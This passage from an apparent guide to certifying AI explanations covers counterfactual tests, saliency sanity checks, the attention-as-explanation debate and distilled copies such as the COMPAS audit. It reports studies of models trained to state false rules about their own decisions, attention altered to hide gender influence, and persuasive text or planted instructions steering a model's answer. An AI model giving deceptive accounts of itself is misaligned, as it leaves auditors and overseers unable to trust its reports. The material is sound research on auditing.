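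Swapping a single field only tests changes the auditor thinks of. It can also miss an influence that works through another field. For example, a model might infer the neighbourhood from the property's value or the branch that took the application, and swapping the postcode changes neither. A separate test that swaps all the related fields together is also worth running.

A clean result can also establish only a limited amount. Suppose the bank approves any application that scores above 0.50. The applicant still gets the loan at 0.78, so the developer retreats to the weaker claim that the postcode never changes a decision. The auditor draws 300 applications at random from those the bank normally receives, swaps the postcode in each, and finds no changed decisions.

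Let p be the share of all applications whose decision such a swap would change. The chance of finding none in 300 independent tries is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0099, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 1%. (The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries.) At a bank with 50,000 applications a year, 1% is 500 applications. The auditor would need about 3,000 swaps without a change to lower the bound to 0.1%, and no number of swaps could prove that a swap never changes a decision.

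The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent, so three hundred swaps on one person's application reveal very little about anyone else. The bound is an average over all applicants, but postcodes matter most for people close to the cut-off. If those people make up 2% of applicants, the sample will contain only about six of them. An auditor should therefore test that group and report its result separately.

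### Comparing with an untrained network

An explanation of what a model learned should change if the learning is undone. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first applies the explanation method to the trained network and to a network of the same design with random weights. If the two explanations look alike, the method is insensitive to what the network learned. The second trains a network on data with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its explanations with those of a network trained on the true labels.

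Adebayo and colleagues tried both tests on saliency maps, which shade the parts of an image that supposedly mattered. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Plain gradients measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel, and GradCAM is a related method that uses one of the later layers. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even when the researchers randomised every layer. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained model.

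Maps from two other methods still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised many layers, although the positive and negative values had been scrambled. A person comparing the pictures would probably have passed both methods. An auditor should therefore compare the maps numerically, including the signs of the values.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the task and the data. If each picture shows one object on an empty background, a map from any network is likely to show that object. The paper instead used pictures of several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, even Guided Backpropagation passed, producing maps that differed from a random network's. A method can therefore fail because of the test images. Passing is also weak evidence, since a method can respond to the weights and still describe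 their effect wrongly.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the comparison to a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparent brain activity. This happened because they tested many brain regions without correcting for chance. The paper argues that AI researchers get similar false positives in random networks, and it recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate that needs a null hypothesis.

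The procedure starts with a measure of how well the explanation fits. For importance scores, this could be the correlation between each input's score and the actual effect of changing that input. The tester applies the same method to B randomised copies of the network and calculates:

p = (1 + number of random copies that fit at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random copies fits as well as the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one does, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

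The paper tested this on BERT, a language model from 2018, using probes, which are small classifiers that try to read a fact from a model's internal values. Here, the fact was whether a sentence from a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those for the same layer in 100 randomly reset copies of the model. In a similar test on grammar, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers may well contain grammatical information too, because much of it comes with the words themselves and random layers preserve it. A developer who compares a probe only with guessing therefore can't tell whether the model computed the information or it was already in the input.

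### Planting a rule and looking for it

Nobody knows the correct explanation for an ordinary model, so a tester can instead train a model to follow a chosen rule and check whether the explanation method finds it. The tester first has to confirm that the model learned the rule. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features responsible for the labels in the data from the features that influence the model. If the labels depend on income but the model has learned to use postcode as a shortcut, a faithful explanation highlights postcode.

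Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, ran a large test of this kind. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions about cases with ten fields, using rules that depended on one to four of them. They kept only models that followed their rule at least 95% of the time. Some models also learned to state their real rule, some to give no explanation, and some to confidently state a false rule built from unrelated fields. In one scenario, the real rule used the level of oversight, whether logging was on and the estimated risk, while the false explanation cited the user's authorisation and trust score.

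A second language model then saw ten of the trained model's decisions, sometimes with one interpretability tool's output, and tried to predict the trained model's decisions in other cases. When the trained models explained themselves truthfully, their explanations were at least as useful for prediction as any tool that analyzed their internals. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based tools raised prediction accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while several tools that were more elaborate gave no reliable benefit.

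That is a small gain for access to a model's internals. It is also awkward for certifiers, because the tools help only when a product's explanations of itself are untruthful, and certifiers can't know that in advance. Real models are also much larger and follow messier rules, so a method that finds planted rules may still fail on the product. Zhong and colleagues argue that the negative results are still informative, because a tool that does poorly with four fields is unlikely to manage a harder case. I see no reason to dispute that, but it means planted rules are more useful for eliminating methods than for approving them.

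### Repeating the explanation

Many explanation methods use random numbers, so the auditor should run them again with a different starting number, or seed. If one run highlights income and debt and the next highlights income and length of employment, the choice of the second factor depends partly on the seed. Repeating the method on a fresh sample of inputs can reveal similar instability.

Retraining a model with a new seed may change how it works, so a different explanation after retraining may be correct. This matters to a certifier if the developer plans to retrain every month and reuse the old explanation under the same certificate. Agreement between runs is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that ignores the model, such as an edge detector, also gives the same picture every time.

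### Three standards for an explanation

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes three standards that interpretability has to meet to count as evaluation. Claims must be falsifiable, meaning that a targeted test could prove them wrong. "The postcode never changes a decision" meets this standard, but "the model considers the applicant's circumstances" fits almost any result. Reproducibility requires a method to find the same mechanism across runs, and the interpretation to hold for unfamiliar inputs. Predictability requires the explanation to correctly predict what the model will do in untested conditions.

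The paper's example is a model that translates "the doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and researchers find a neuron that is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men, which would not. Both explanations fit all the training data, but they make different predictions about a sentence that mentions a female doctor, so researchers can use such a sentence to test them.

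Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against these standards. Sparse autoencoders re-express a model's internal values as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Concept bottleneck models base their outputs on concepts that experts have named.

| Method | Falsifiability | Reproducibility | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
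| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family of methods meets all three standards, and attention meets none. The ratings are judgements from a position paper and don't cover transparent copies or written rationales. Attention's low rating on falsifiability draws on an older complaint that heat maps help researchers form intuitions but don't commit them to any claim that a test could refute. A developer can make such a claim, for example that removing all the pale words will move the output by less than 0.05, and an auditor can test it. But if the claim passes, the certifier is relying on the erasure test, and the map was used only to choose which words to erase.

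### What each kind of evidence can show

Several explanations can pass even a good test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. A network receives an input of 0 or 1, and two internal parts, A and B, each copy it. The output is 1 if either part is 1. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that mentions only B. More data from normal operation can't distinguish them, and neither can a preference for simplicity, since they are equally simple. Distinguishing them requires changing the network's internal values. If A is set to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation with only A in the same way.

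In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations. The paper therefore recommends reporting every explanation consistent with the evidence instead of picking one. Some engineers would reply that an explanation only has to be useful. The paper partly accepts this, but notes that a test of usefulness with no null hypothesis can also produce false positives.

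*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy to determine which claims a study can support. The hierarchy has three levels: association (does A go along with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (in this case, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher level.

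The paper applies this to a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from the values in some layer, researchers may say that refusal is readable there, but not that the layer produces it. If editing those values changes how often the model refuses, they may say that the edit affects refusal on the prompts they tried, but not that they have found the only mechanism or that the edit will work against new attempts to trick the model. To say that a different value would have stopped a particular harmful answer, they need counterfactual evidence, which requires specifying what else stays fixed.

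Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims about the internals of models, drawn from 50 papers. Roughly half used words that readers could take to mean more than the evidence supported, such as "encodes" when the result showed only that editing some internal values changed the model's behaviour. They call the study a pilot and attribute the gap more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

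Auditors who change inputs are in a stronger position than researchers who study internals. If the bank's model always gives the same output for the same application, the auditor can rerun one person's application with a new postcode and see what the model would have done. The result applies only to that application with every other field unchanged, not to what would have happened if the applicant had actually lived elsewhere, where the rent and branch might also differ. The 300 swaps support a separate claim about how often changing the postcode alters decisions across the bank's applicants. Neither result identifies the mechanism inside the model.

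## Attention weights as evidence

Developers like attention maps because the numbers come from the model's own computation. When the hospital's developer colours in a referral letter, the colours show weights that the network used while producing its output. A certifier still has to find out whether a word's weight shows how much that word affected the output. Researchers have argued about this since 2019, and they now have better evidence because they can change the weights inside a running model and see how its output changes.

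### What a weight measures

A transformer multiplies the vector at each position by each of three learned matrices to get three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update one position, it compares that position's query with the key of every position it may draw on. The score for each comparison is s = (q · k) / √d, where q · k is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries and d is the number of entries in the key. Softmax, the exponential rule given earlier, turns these scores into the weights for the sum of the values.

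Attention weights depend only on queries and keys, but the amount each word adds to the weighted sum also depends on its value. If, for simplicity, the values are single numbers, a word with a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.5 adds 0.4 to the sum, and a word with a weight of 0.2 and a value of 4 adds 0.8. A heat map of the weights would shade the first word four times as strongly as the second, although the second contributes twice as much.

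In a real model, each value is a vector with many entries, which makes the weights even harder to interpret. Two large contributions can cancel out, or a contribution can point in a direction that has no effect on the rest of the network. Softmax also never produces a weight of exactly zero, so even the palest word in a heat map contributes something to the output.

Each head has its own three matrices. The network joins the results of all the heads in a layer, multiplies them by another matrix and adds the outcome to the vector already at that position. Further arithmetic then processes each position separately before the next layer begins. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, which makes 144 tables of weights for a single text, and none of them is the model's overall weighting of the words. Averaging them can hide a large weight in one head. If one of 12 heads puts all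 its weight on the patient's address and the other 11 put almost none there, the average is about 0.08.

### How information moves between positions

A heat map labels each position with its original word, but the vector there soon contains information from other words. Suppose a letter says that the patient's chest pain has resolved, and a two-layer model reads it in both directions. In the first layer, attention from "pain" has a weight of 0.6 on "resolved" and 0.4 on "pain" itself. In the second layer, attention from the summary position, which the model uses to compute its answer, has a weight of 0.9 on "pain" and 0.1 on "resolved".

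A map of the second layer's attention weights shows "pain" heavily shaded and "resolved" pale. Much of the information that the summary position received from "pain" may have come from "resolved" one layer earlier, so a doctor who concluded from the map that the model had not used "resolved" could be wrong. Maps of the final layer are common and are the most exposed to this problem, because every earlier layer can mix information between words.

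### The case against attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention in older models that apply one layer of attention to the output of a recurrent network. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and carries information along, so its vector for one word can reflect any other. For comparison, they also trained simpler models that process each word separately before attention combines the resulting vectors. The tasks included judging film reviews, identifying diabetes from hospital discharge summaries and answering questions about news articles.

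They first ranked the words in each text by attention weight and by gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The mean τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the recurrent models, depending on the task and the predicted class, and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the simple models. Without ties, a τ of 0.08 means the rankings agree on 54% of pairs, barely better than chance, while 0.84 means they agree on 92%.

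The results for the recurrent models were similar when the researchers ranked words by how much removing each one changed the output, with a mean τ of 0.05 to 0.44. Jain and Wallace suspected that mixing was the cause, and the much better results for models without mixing support this.

"Attention is not Explanation" also tested whether different weights would have changed the model's prediction. The researchers shuffled the weights among the words of each text 100 times, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and recorded the median change in the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", and the model's output was 0.01, which is strongly negative. A very different set of weights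 highlighted "was" instead and still gave an output of 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

Attention weights were better evidence for some texts. When the model identified diabetes from a discharge summary, changing the weights usually changed the output. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words are very strong signs of diabetes, so the prediction changes sharply if the model gives them too little weight. An attention map may be more informative in such cases than when the evidence is spread across a long text.

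*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) repeated the tests on patient records. The models predicted, for example, whether a patient would return to intensive care within 30 days or die within a year. The mean τ between attention and gradients was 0.24 to 0.49 for recurrent models and 0.55 to 0.89 for simple ones.

They also replaced the recurrent models' attention weights with weights from a separate, much simpler model that scores each word by itself. On the one-year mortality task, this lowered accuracy only from 0.83 to 0.80, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On complications after knee surgery, accuracy rose from 0.79 to 0.81. Recurrent models trained without attention scored 0.74 and 0.66 on the same tasks. Attention can evidently improve a model considerably even if its particular weights don't explain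 the model's decisions.

### Removing the most heavily weighted parts

These comparisons treat gradients as a standard, but Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not the ground truth. They also acknowledge that the many irrelevant words in a text may add noise and lower τ. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a later objection that agreement between methods is a poor test in general, because it assumes that one of them is nearly right. Several popular methods agree little with one another.

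Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and ran the remainder of the model to see whether its decision changed. This test is lenient because it measures only whether the weights identify the important inputs to the attention layer, and doesn't account for any mixing that happened before that layer.

In one set of models that Serrano and Smith tested, the final attention layer weighted whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. They removed the sentence with the highest weight and, separately, a random one. In 8 to 12% of cases across four datasets, removing the top sentence changed the decision but removing the random one did not. The reverse was much rarer, so the weights contained some information. But in 84 to 90% of cases, neither removal changed the decision, probably in part because some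 sentences were redundant.

The researchers then removed items in order of attention weight until the model's decision changed, and compared the number of removals with that for other orders. Ordering by attention usually took fewer removals than a random order, but often more than an order based on gradients. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information before the attention layer, the gradient order took fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the test texts. A developer who presents the top few words of an attention heat map as the reason for a decision may therefore be leaving out words that matter more.

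### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients but rejected the experiment with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from a trained model and set them by hand, separately for each text, whereas the parts of a model that compute the weights and the parts that use them develop together during training. Nobody had shown that any trained model would produce the alternative weights. It is also unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result, since the average film review in the data has 179 words and the model reduces them to a single number.

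Their second objection was that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing *the* explanation, so finding another set of weights does not show that the first was false. This is reasonable if the developer only wants to show that "chest pain" helped to make a letter urgent. It is less helpful to a developer who wants to show that the address played no part, because an attention map that is one of several possible explanations can't rule out that the address mattered.

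Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest was to train a model with equal weights on every word and see whether it performed worse. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. F1 fell only slightly on two news tasks that Jain and Wallace had used, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that these tasks could not settle the dispute, because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". F1 fell further on the diabetes task, from 0.775 to 0.706.

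They also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention weights normally vary. The weights varied little on short film-review sentences, but on discharge summaries of patients without diabetes they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights no longer looked unusual. This weakens the original experiment, but it should worry a certifier, since two equally good models from the same developer could produce quite different attention maps for the same letter.

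For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simple model that processed each word without its neighbours and forced it to use weights supplied from elsewhere. On the diabetes task, this model scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with weights from the recurrent model. The recurrent model's attention weights therefore reflected which words are good evidence of diabetes. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe this as a measure of importance that does not depend on the model, whereas a certifier wants to know which words the recurrent model relied on.

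Finally, they trained whole models to match the original's predictions while making their attention as different as possible. The quantity to minimise was:

(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention)

A larger λ puts more emphasis on changing the attention. On long film reviews, one such model had an F1 of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. Its outputs differed from the original's by an average of 0.014, and its attention by 0.405 out of a maximum of about 0.69. So real models can make almost the same predictions with substantially different attention, although the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had created by hand. These models' attention was also a poor guide for the simple word-by-word model on three of the four tasks. On the film reviews, the simple model's F1 was 0.700 with the altered attention weights and 0.905 with the original weights.

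Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a decision depends on what people mean by an explanation. If they want a plausible account, it doesn't matter that other accounts exist, and researchers should judge attention maps by asking people about them. The altered models are a reason for doubt if people want a faithful account. Chaszczewicz adds that other researchers criticised both sides for testing only one type of language task, and reported that attention explains more in others. These arguments don't make the hospital's map adequate evidence for the claim about addresses, because the certifier needs a faithful account and Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence is strongest for plausible ones.

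### Changing attention in today's language models

The 2019 experiments mostly used small recurrent models with a single layer of attention. Researchers have since run more direct tests on transformers, and in several studies from 2026 they changed the attention in a language model and measured the model's behaviour.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten open models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes, but models often answer no when X is false, apparently because they check whether X is true instead of whether the user believes it. For each false X, Nguyen and Salim measured how much attention the last position in the prompt gave to X, averaged over all heads and layers. This attention was higher for wrong answers than for right ones in all ten models, and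 the difference was statistically significant in nine. A map of these averages would seem to show that attention to X causes the mistake.

To find out, Nguyen and Salim subtracted a constant from the attention scores for X while the model produced its answer. Subtracting 2, for example, multiplies the weight on X by e⁻², or about 0.14, before softmax rescales the weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy from 73.9% to 82.4%. Accuracy on a control question, whether X is true, fell by only about one percentage point, so the gain did not come simply from the model answering yes more often. In Qwen 3.5 9B, the best setting raised accuracy by less than one point, which could be due to chance. The other eight models showed smaller, mixed or no effects. Attention was associated with the error in nine of the ten models, but changing it clearly improved accuracy only in Llama.

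A plain instruction not to check facts had a much larger effect, raising accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over all ten models and four ways of stating a belief. Anyone who can prompt the model can run that test without access to its attention weights.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased attention instead. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a model retain earlier context, so they added a constant to the attention scores for those positions. Attention to them rose by 16 to 24%, but two of the four models showed no significant improvement. A third, OPT-1.3B, did better over short distances and worse over longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. The fourth seemed to get worse, though that result comes from only two runs. Dangal and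 Shakya conclude that these words and punctuation marks matter because of the information their vectors contain rather than the attention they receive. The evidence is fairly weak, since the models were small and the researchers confirmed the rise in attention only for words five positions away.

*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of intervention in a model's context. The kind that received the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour, and the only kind that had an effect ranked third in attention.

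In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) give the best recent example of attention that does explain an output. They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly and added a passage that argued for a wrong option and led the model to choose it. They then reran the model with the passage but replaced one component's output with its output from the run without the passage. If this made the correct answer more probable, that component had carried some of the passage's influence. Only a few attention heads in the middle layers made any difference. In Llama 3, the most important was head 24 of layer 17.

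Sun and colleagues found that this head mostly copies whichever option it attends to. If it attends to option B, it writes a vector that stands for B, and the model tends to answer B. The persuasive passage works by moving the head's attention to the wrong option. The researchers found the same mechanism in four model families, and in a task where a model had to choose the best web source and one document contained a planted instruction.

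An attention map of the right head, on the right kind of question, can show quite directly why the model chose an answer. But nobody could have picked out head 24 of layer 17 by looking at heat maps. The researchers had to intervene on every head, then work out what this one outputs. Their result may also help explain why broader measures fail. If a handful of heads determine the answer, an average over all heads and layers mostly describes heads that have little effect on it.

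Interventions on attention heads can also mislead. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) points out that when one head is removed, others may compensate, so an important head can look dispensable. Removal may also push the network into states that never occur in normal use, a problem shared by erasure tests on inputs. A single head may perform several functions, so removing it can show that it matters without showing what it does.

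### Rollout, value weighting and gradients

Researchers have proposed several ways to make attention maps more faithful. Attention rollout accounts for mixing by multiplying the tables of weights from successive layers to trace each position back to the original words. In the example of the resolved chest pain, "resolved" gets 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 through "pain". If the position of "resolved" kept only its own content in the first layer, the word gets another 0.1 directly, for a total of 0.64. "Pain" gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. In the final layer's map, "resolved" had only 0.1 and "pain" had 0.9.

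Rollout still assumes that a weight is a contribution. Value-weighted attention corrects this by multiplying each weight by the size of the value it applies to, which would rank the two words in the earlier numerical example correctly. It doesn't show whether later layers use the contribution, and by itself it doesn't trace the mixing.

A third approach multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that weight. A weight of 0.2 with a gradient of 0.9 scores 0.18, higher than a weight of 0.8 with a gradient of 0.1, which scores 0.08. The gradient reflects all the computation between the weight and the output, so it covers the later layers that value weighting leaves out. Serrano and Smith found that removing items in order of this product often changed the decision after slightly fewer removals than ordering them by gradient alone.

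*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) reports erasure tests on BERT text classifiers. The table gives the comprehensiveness scores, where higher is better.

| Method | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention from the summary position | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
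| Attention × gradient, all positions | 0.152 | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Attention × gradient, summary position only | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Attention alone easily beat randomly chosen words, so it is not meaningless. The best combination of attention and gradients did much better and roughly matched SHAP, though SHAP was better on sufficiency for the full reviews and the news. Another version with gradients, which used all positions, did slightly worse than attention alone on the full reviews. A developer could have called either version "gradient-weighted attention", which is a good reason to ask for the exact formula.

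These combinations also take less compute than SHAP, because they need only one run of the model and one calculation of gradients, while SHAP needs many runs. But unlike SHAP, they require access to the model's internals. The versions in the table also set negative gradients to zero, so they leave out any attention that counted against the output. If an address lowered a patient's priority without changing the final mark, such a map might not show the effect.

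Eggen and colleagues did not test rollout or value-weighted attention, so these scores are not evidence for either method. A developer who uses one of them should run the erasure tests on the certified model, with random words and plain attention for comparison. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights of trained models, but Eggen and colleagues chose not to, because they agree with Wiegreffe and Pinter that the result is a model nobody trained. Their combinations have therefore passed the erasure tests but have not yet been tested by altering weights.

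### What a certifier can conclude from a map

Suppose the hospital's developer supplies a hundred attention maps in which the address is pale. The maps show that the displayed heads and layers gave the address little weight in those hundred letters, but not that the address had little effect on the output. The certifier can check the weights by running the same version of the model. The developer may even have had a reason to keep the address pale. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed three readers predictions from equally accurate models. The readers judged 66% of the predictions to be influenced by gender when they saw ordinary attention, and none when they saw altered attention.

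Suppose a certifier must check that an address in the input doesn't affect the mark a system gives. High attention weight on the address is more useful to the certifier than low weight. It doesn't prove that the address affected the mark, but it is a good reason to swap addresses and see whether the mark changes. The certifier should run the same test when the weight is low, because the requirement concerns the output and not the weights.

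Some designs do justify a stronger conclusion. In the simple models that Jain and Wallace used for comparison, each word's vector h depends on that word alone, and the model computes its final score as:

θ · (α₁h₁ + … + αₙhₙ) = α₁(θ · h₁) + … + αₙ(θ · hₙ)

Each word contributes exactly α(θ · h) to the score, where α is the word's attention weight and θ is a fixed list of learned numbers. A developer with such a model should report these products instead of the weights alone. But removing a word changes the score by a different amount than its product, because softmax redistributes the word's weight among the others.

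Designers can also block a transformer's attention to part of its input, such as the patient's address in a letter. If no other position can attend to the address in any layer, and the output is taken from another position, the wording of the address can't affect the output. This follows from the design, so a certifier can verify it in the code. Deleting the address before the letter is given to the model is a simpler way to achieve the same thing. With either method, the name of the doctor's surgery may still reveal where the patient lives.

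A developer who wants an ordinary transformer's attention map to count as evidence has to do something like what Sun and colleagues did: name the head, state what it does, change its attention in the certified model and show that the output changes as predicted. This gives the certifier a claim that a test could refute, which heat maps seldom do. The developer has to repeat the work after retraining.

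Attention maps may have a more modest use in monitoring. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attention patterns can distinguish a model's correct outputs from its incorrect ones. A hospital could use such a signal to send doubtful letters to a nurse. It would need to show that the signal catches errors often enough, but not that attention caused the errors.

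## Transparent copies made by distillation

An attention map covers one letter at a time, whereas a transparent copy should show how the model treats every letter, which would be far more useful to a certifier. But the copy is a separate model, so findings about it apply to the original only where the two agree. Most of the work is finding where they differ.

### Making a copy and checking it

Suppose the hospital's developer wants a decision tree that imitates the model for referral letters. The developer runs the model on perhaps 50,000 old letters and uses its marks as the labels, so nobody has to decide which letters were really urgent. The developer then describes each letter using features people understand, such as whether it mentions chest pain, and fits a tree that predicts the mark from those features. Next, the developer measures fidelity on letters kept out of the fitting, and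 again on rare but important groups, such as letters about infants. The developer studies the tree only after these checks, because there is little point in studying a poor copy.

A student model distilled for an audit has to be readable and has to reproduce the teacher's mistakes, since the auditor is looking for them. When a company distils a model only to make it cheaper to run, the student can be another unreadable neural network, and it can correct some of the teacher's mistakes.

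### What a fidelity score can hide

If the hospital's model marks 5% of letters urgent, a copy that calls every letter routine agrees with it 95% of the time. An auditor should therefore ask for separate fidelity figures for urgent and routine letters, which for this copy would be 0% and 100%.

A copy can also agree with an accurate model just by giving correct answers. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) made short rules that imitate small language models trained to sort texts, for example into spam and ordinary messages. Rules with 16 variables agreed with the models on 88.8% of test texts, averaged over six tasks. When the researchers kept the same variables but refitted the rules to the correct answers instead of the models' answers, agreement with the models was 88.7%. On the 281 texts that the models got wrong, the original rules gave the model's answer only 66.2% of the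 time. A certifier who wants to know how a model fails should ask for the agreement rate on texts the model got wrong.

Fidelity also counts every disagreement equally, which can be misleading. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) illustrate this with a game in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. The teacher walks left along a corridor and steps down at one particular square to collect a prize. A student that always goes left has nearly perfect fidelity, because it differs from the teacher only at that square, but it wins nothing. A student that always goes right matches the teacher almost nowhere, yet reaches a slightly smaller prize at the other end. In the hospital, a copy that differs from the model on one letter in a thousand could still be useless if those are the letters about heart attacks.

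### Auditing a score from past cases

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) designed *Distill-and-Compare* for auditors who can't run the model. These auditors may have only a table of past cases, with each person's features, their score and what happened to them afterwards.

The method trains two transparent models on the same table. The mimic model predicts the score, and the outcome model predicts what actually happened, such as whether the person reoffended. Both have an additive form:

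prediction = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + … + hₙ(xₙ) + terms for pairs of features

Each h is a curve that gives one feature's contribution. For yes-or-no outcomes, the contributions sum to the log-odds rather than the probability. Because each model adds its contributions together, the auditor can subtract the outcome model's curve for age from the mimic model's and see at which ages the score assigns more risk than the outcomes justify. There is no similarly obvious way to subtract one decision tree from another. Tan and colleagues also calculate confidence intervals for the differences, so that an auditor doesn't mistake noise for a finding.

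The researchers first tried the method on scores whose workings they already knew. One was a simple score for whether a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. The researchers used it to label 126,457 stops, each described by 40 features. The mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other feature a weight of 0. This was an easy test because the score is a sum, which the mimic model could represent exactly.

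A harder case was a Chicago police score that estimates a person's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The published data have 16 features, of which the police say the score uses 8. The mimic model gave weight to those 8 and none to the others, which include race and sex. The outcome model did give weight to the others, so they contained useful information that the score did not use.

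Tan and colleagues then audited COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending, using data that the news organisation ProPublica had obtained from a Florida county. The mimic and outcome models agreed on the effect of previous offences. They disagreed on people over 70 and on people aged 18 and 19, whom the mimic model rated low risk although the outcomes suggested they had the highest risk of any age. The mimic model also gave higher risk to African Americans and women, and lower risk to white people and men, than the outcome model did.

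The results have several possible explanations, the most obvious being that COMPAS is biased against African Americans and women. Only 3% of the people in the data were aged 18 to 20, 0.5% were over 70 and 19% were women, so either model may be inaccurate for those groups. COMPAS may have a simpler form than the outcome model, and its makers may have deliberately kept it simple at extreme ages. It may also use features that the data don't contain. The recorded outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination, in which case they are a poor standard for judging the score. Tan and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is right without further tests.

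They do have a test for missing features. If the score uses a feature that the table lacks, and that feature helps to predict outcomes, both models will tend to make errors on the same people, so their errors will be correlated. The correlation was close to zero for the other three scores they audited, but for COMPAS the 95% confidence interval was 0.10 to 0.13. This correlation is small but hard to attribute to chance. The test would miss a feature that COMPAS uses but that doesn't predict reoffending, which is a serious gap if the auditor is looking for an arbitrary or unfair input.

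The mimic model also matched COMPAS poorly. Its typical error (the root-mean-square error, which counts large misses more heavily) was about 2 points on COMPAS's scale of 1 to 10. A random forest, a more flexible model, did no better. The findings about race and sex come from this inaccurate copy, so they don't establish how COMPAS works, though they are good reasons to demand access to it. Even a perfect mimic wouldn't show that COMPAS uses race as an input, because a copy can assign weight to race when the original instead uses something correlated with it.

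### Copies chosen to look fair

Tan and colleagues built their own copies, but when the developer supplies the copy, the certifier has to consider how the developer chose it. *Fairwashing* (2019) describes a company that searches for a readable copy of its model that is fairer than the original, then shows the copy to an auditor as an explanation.

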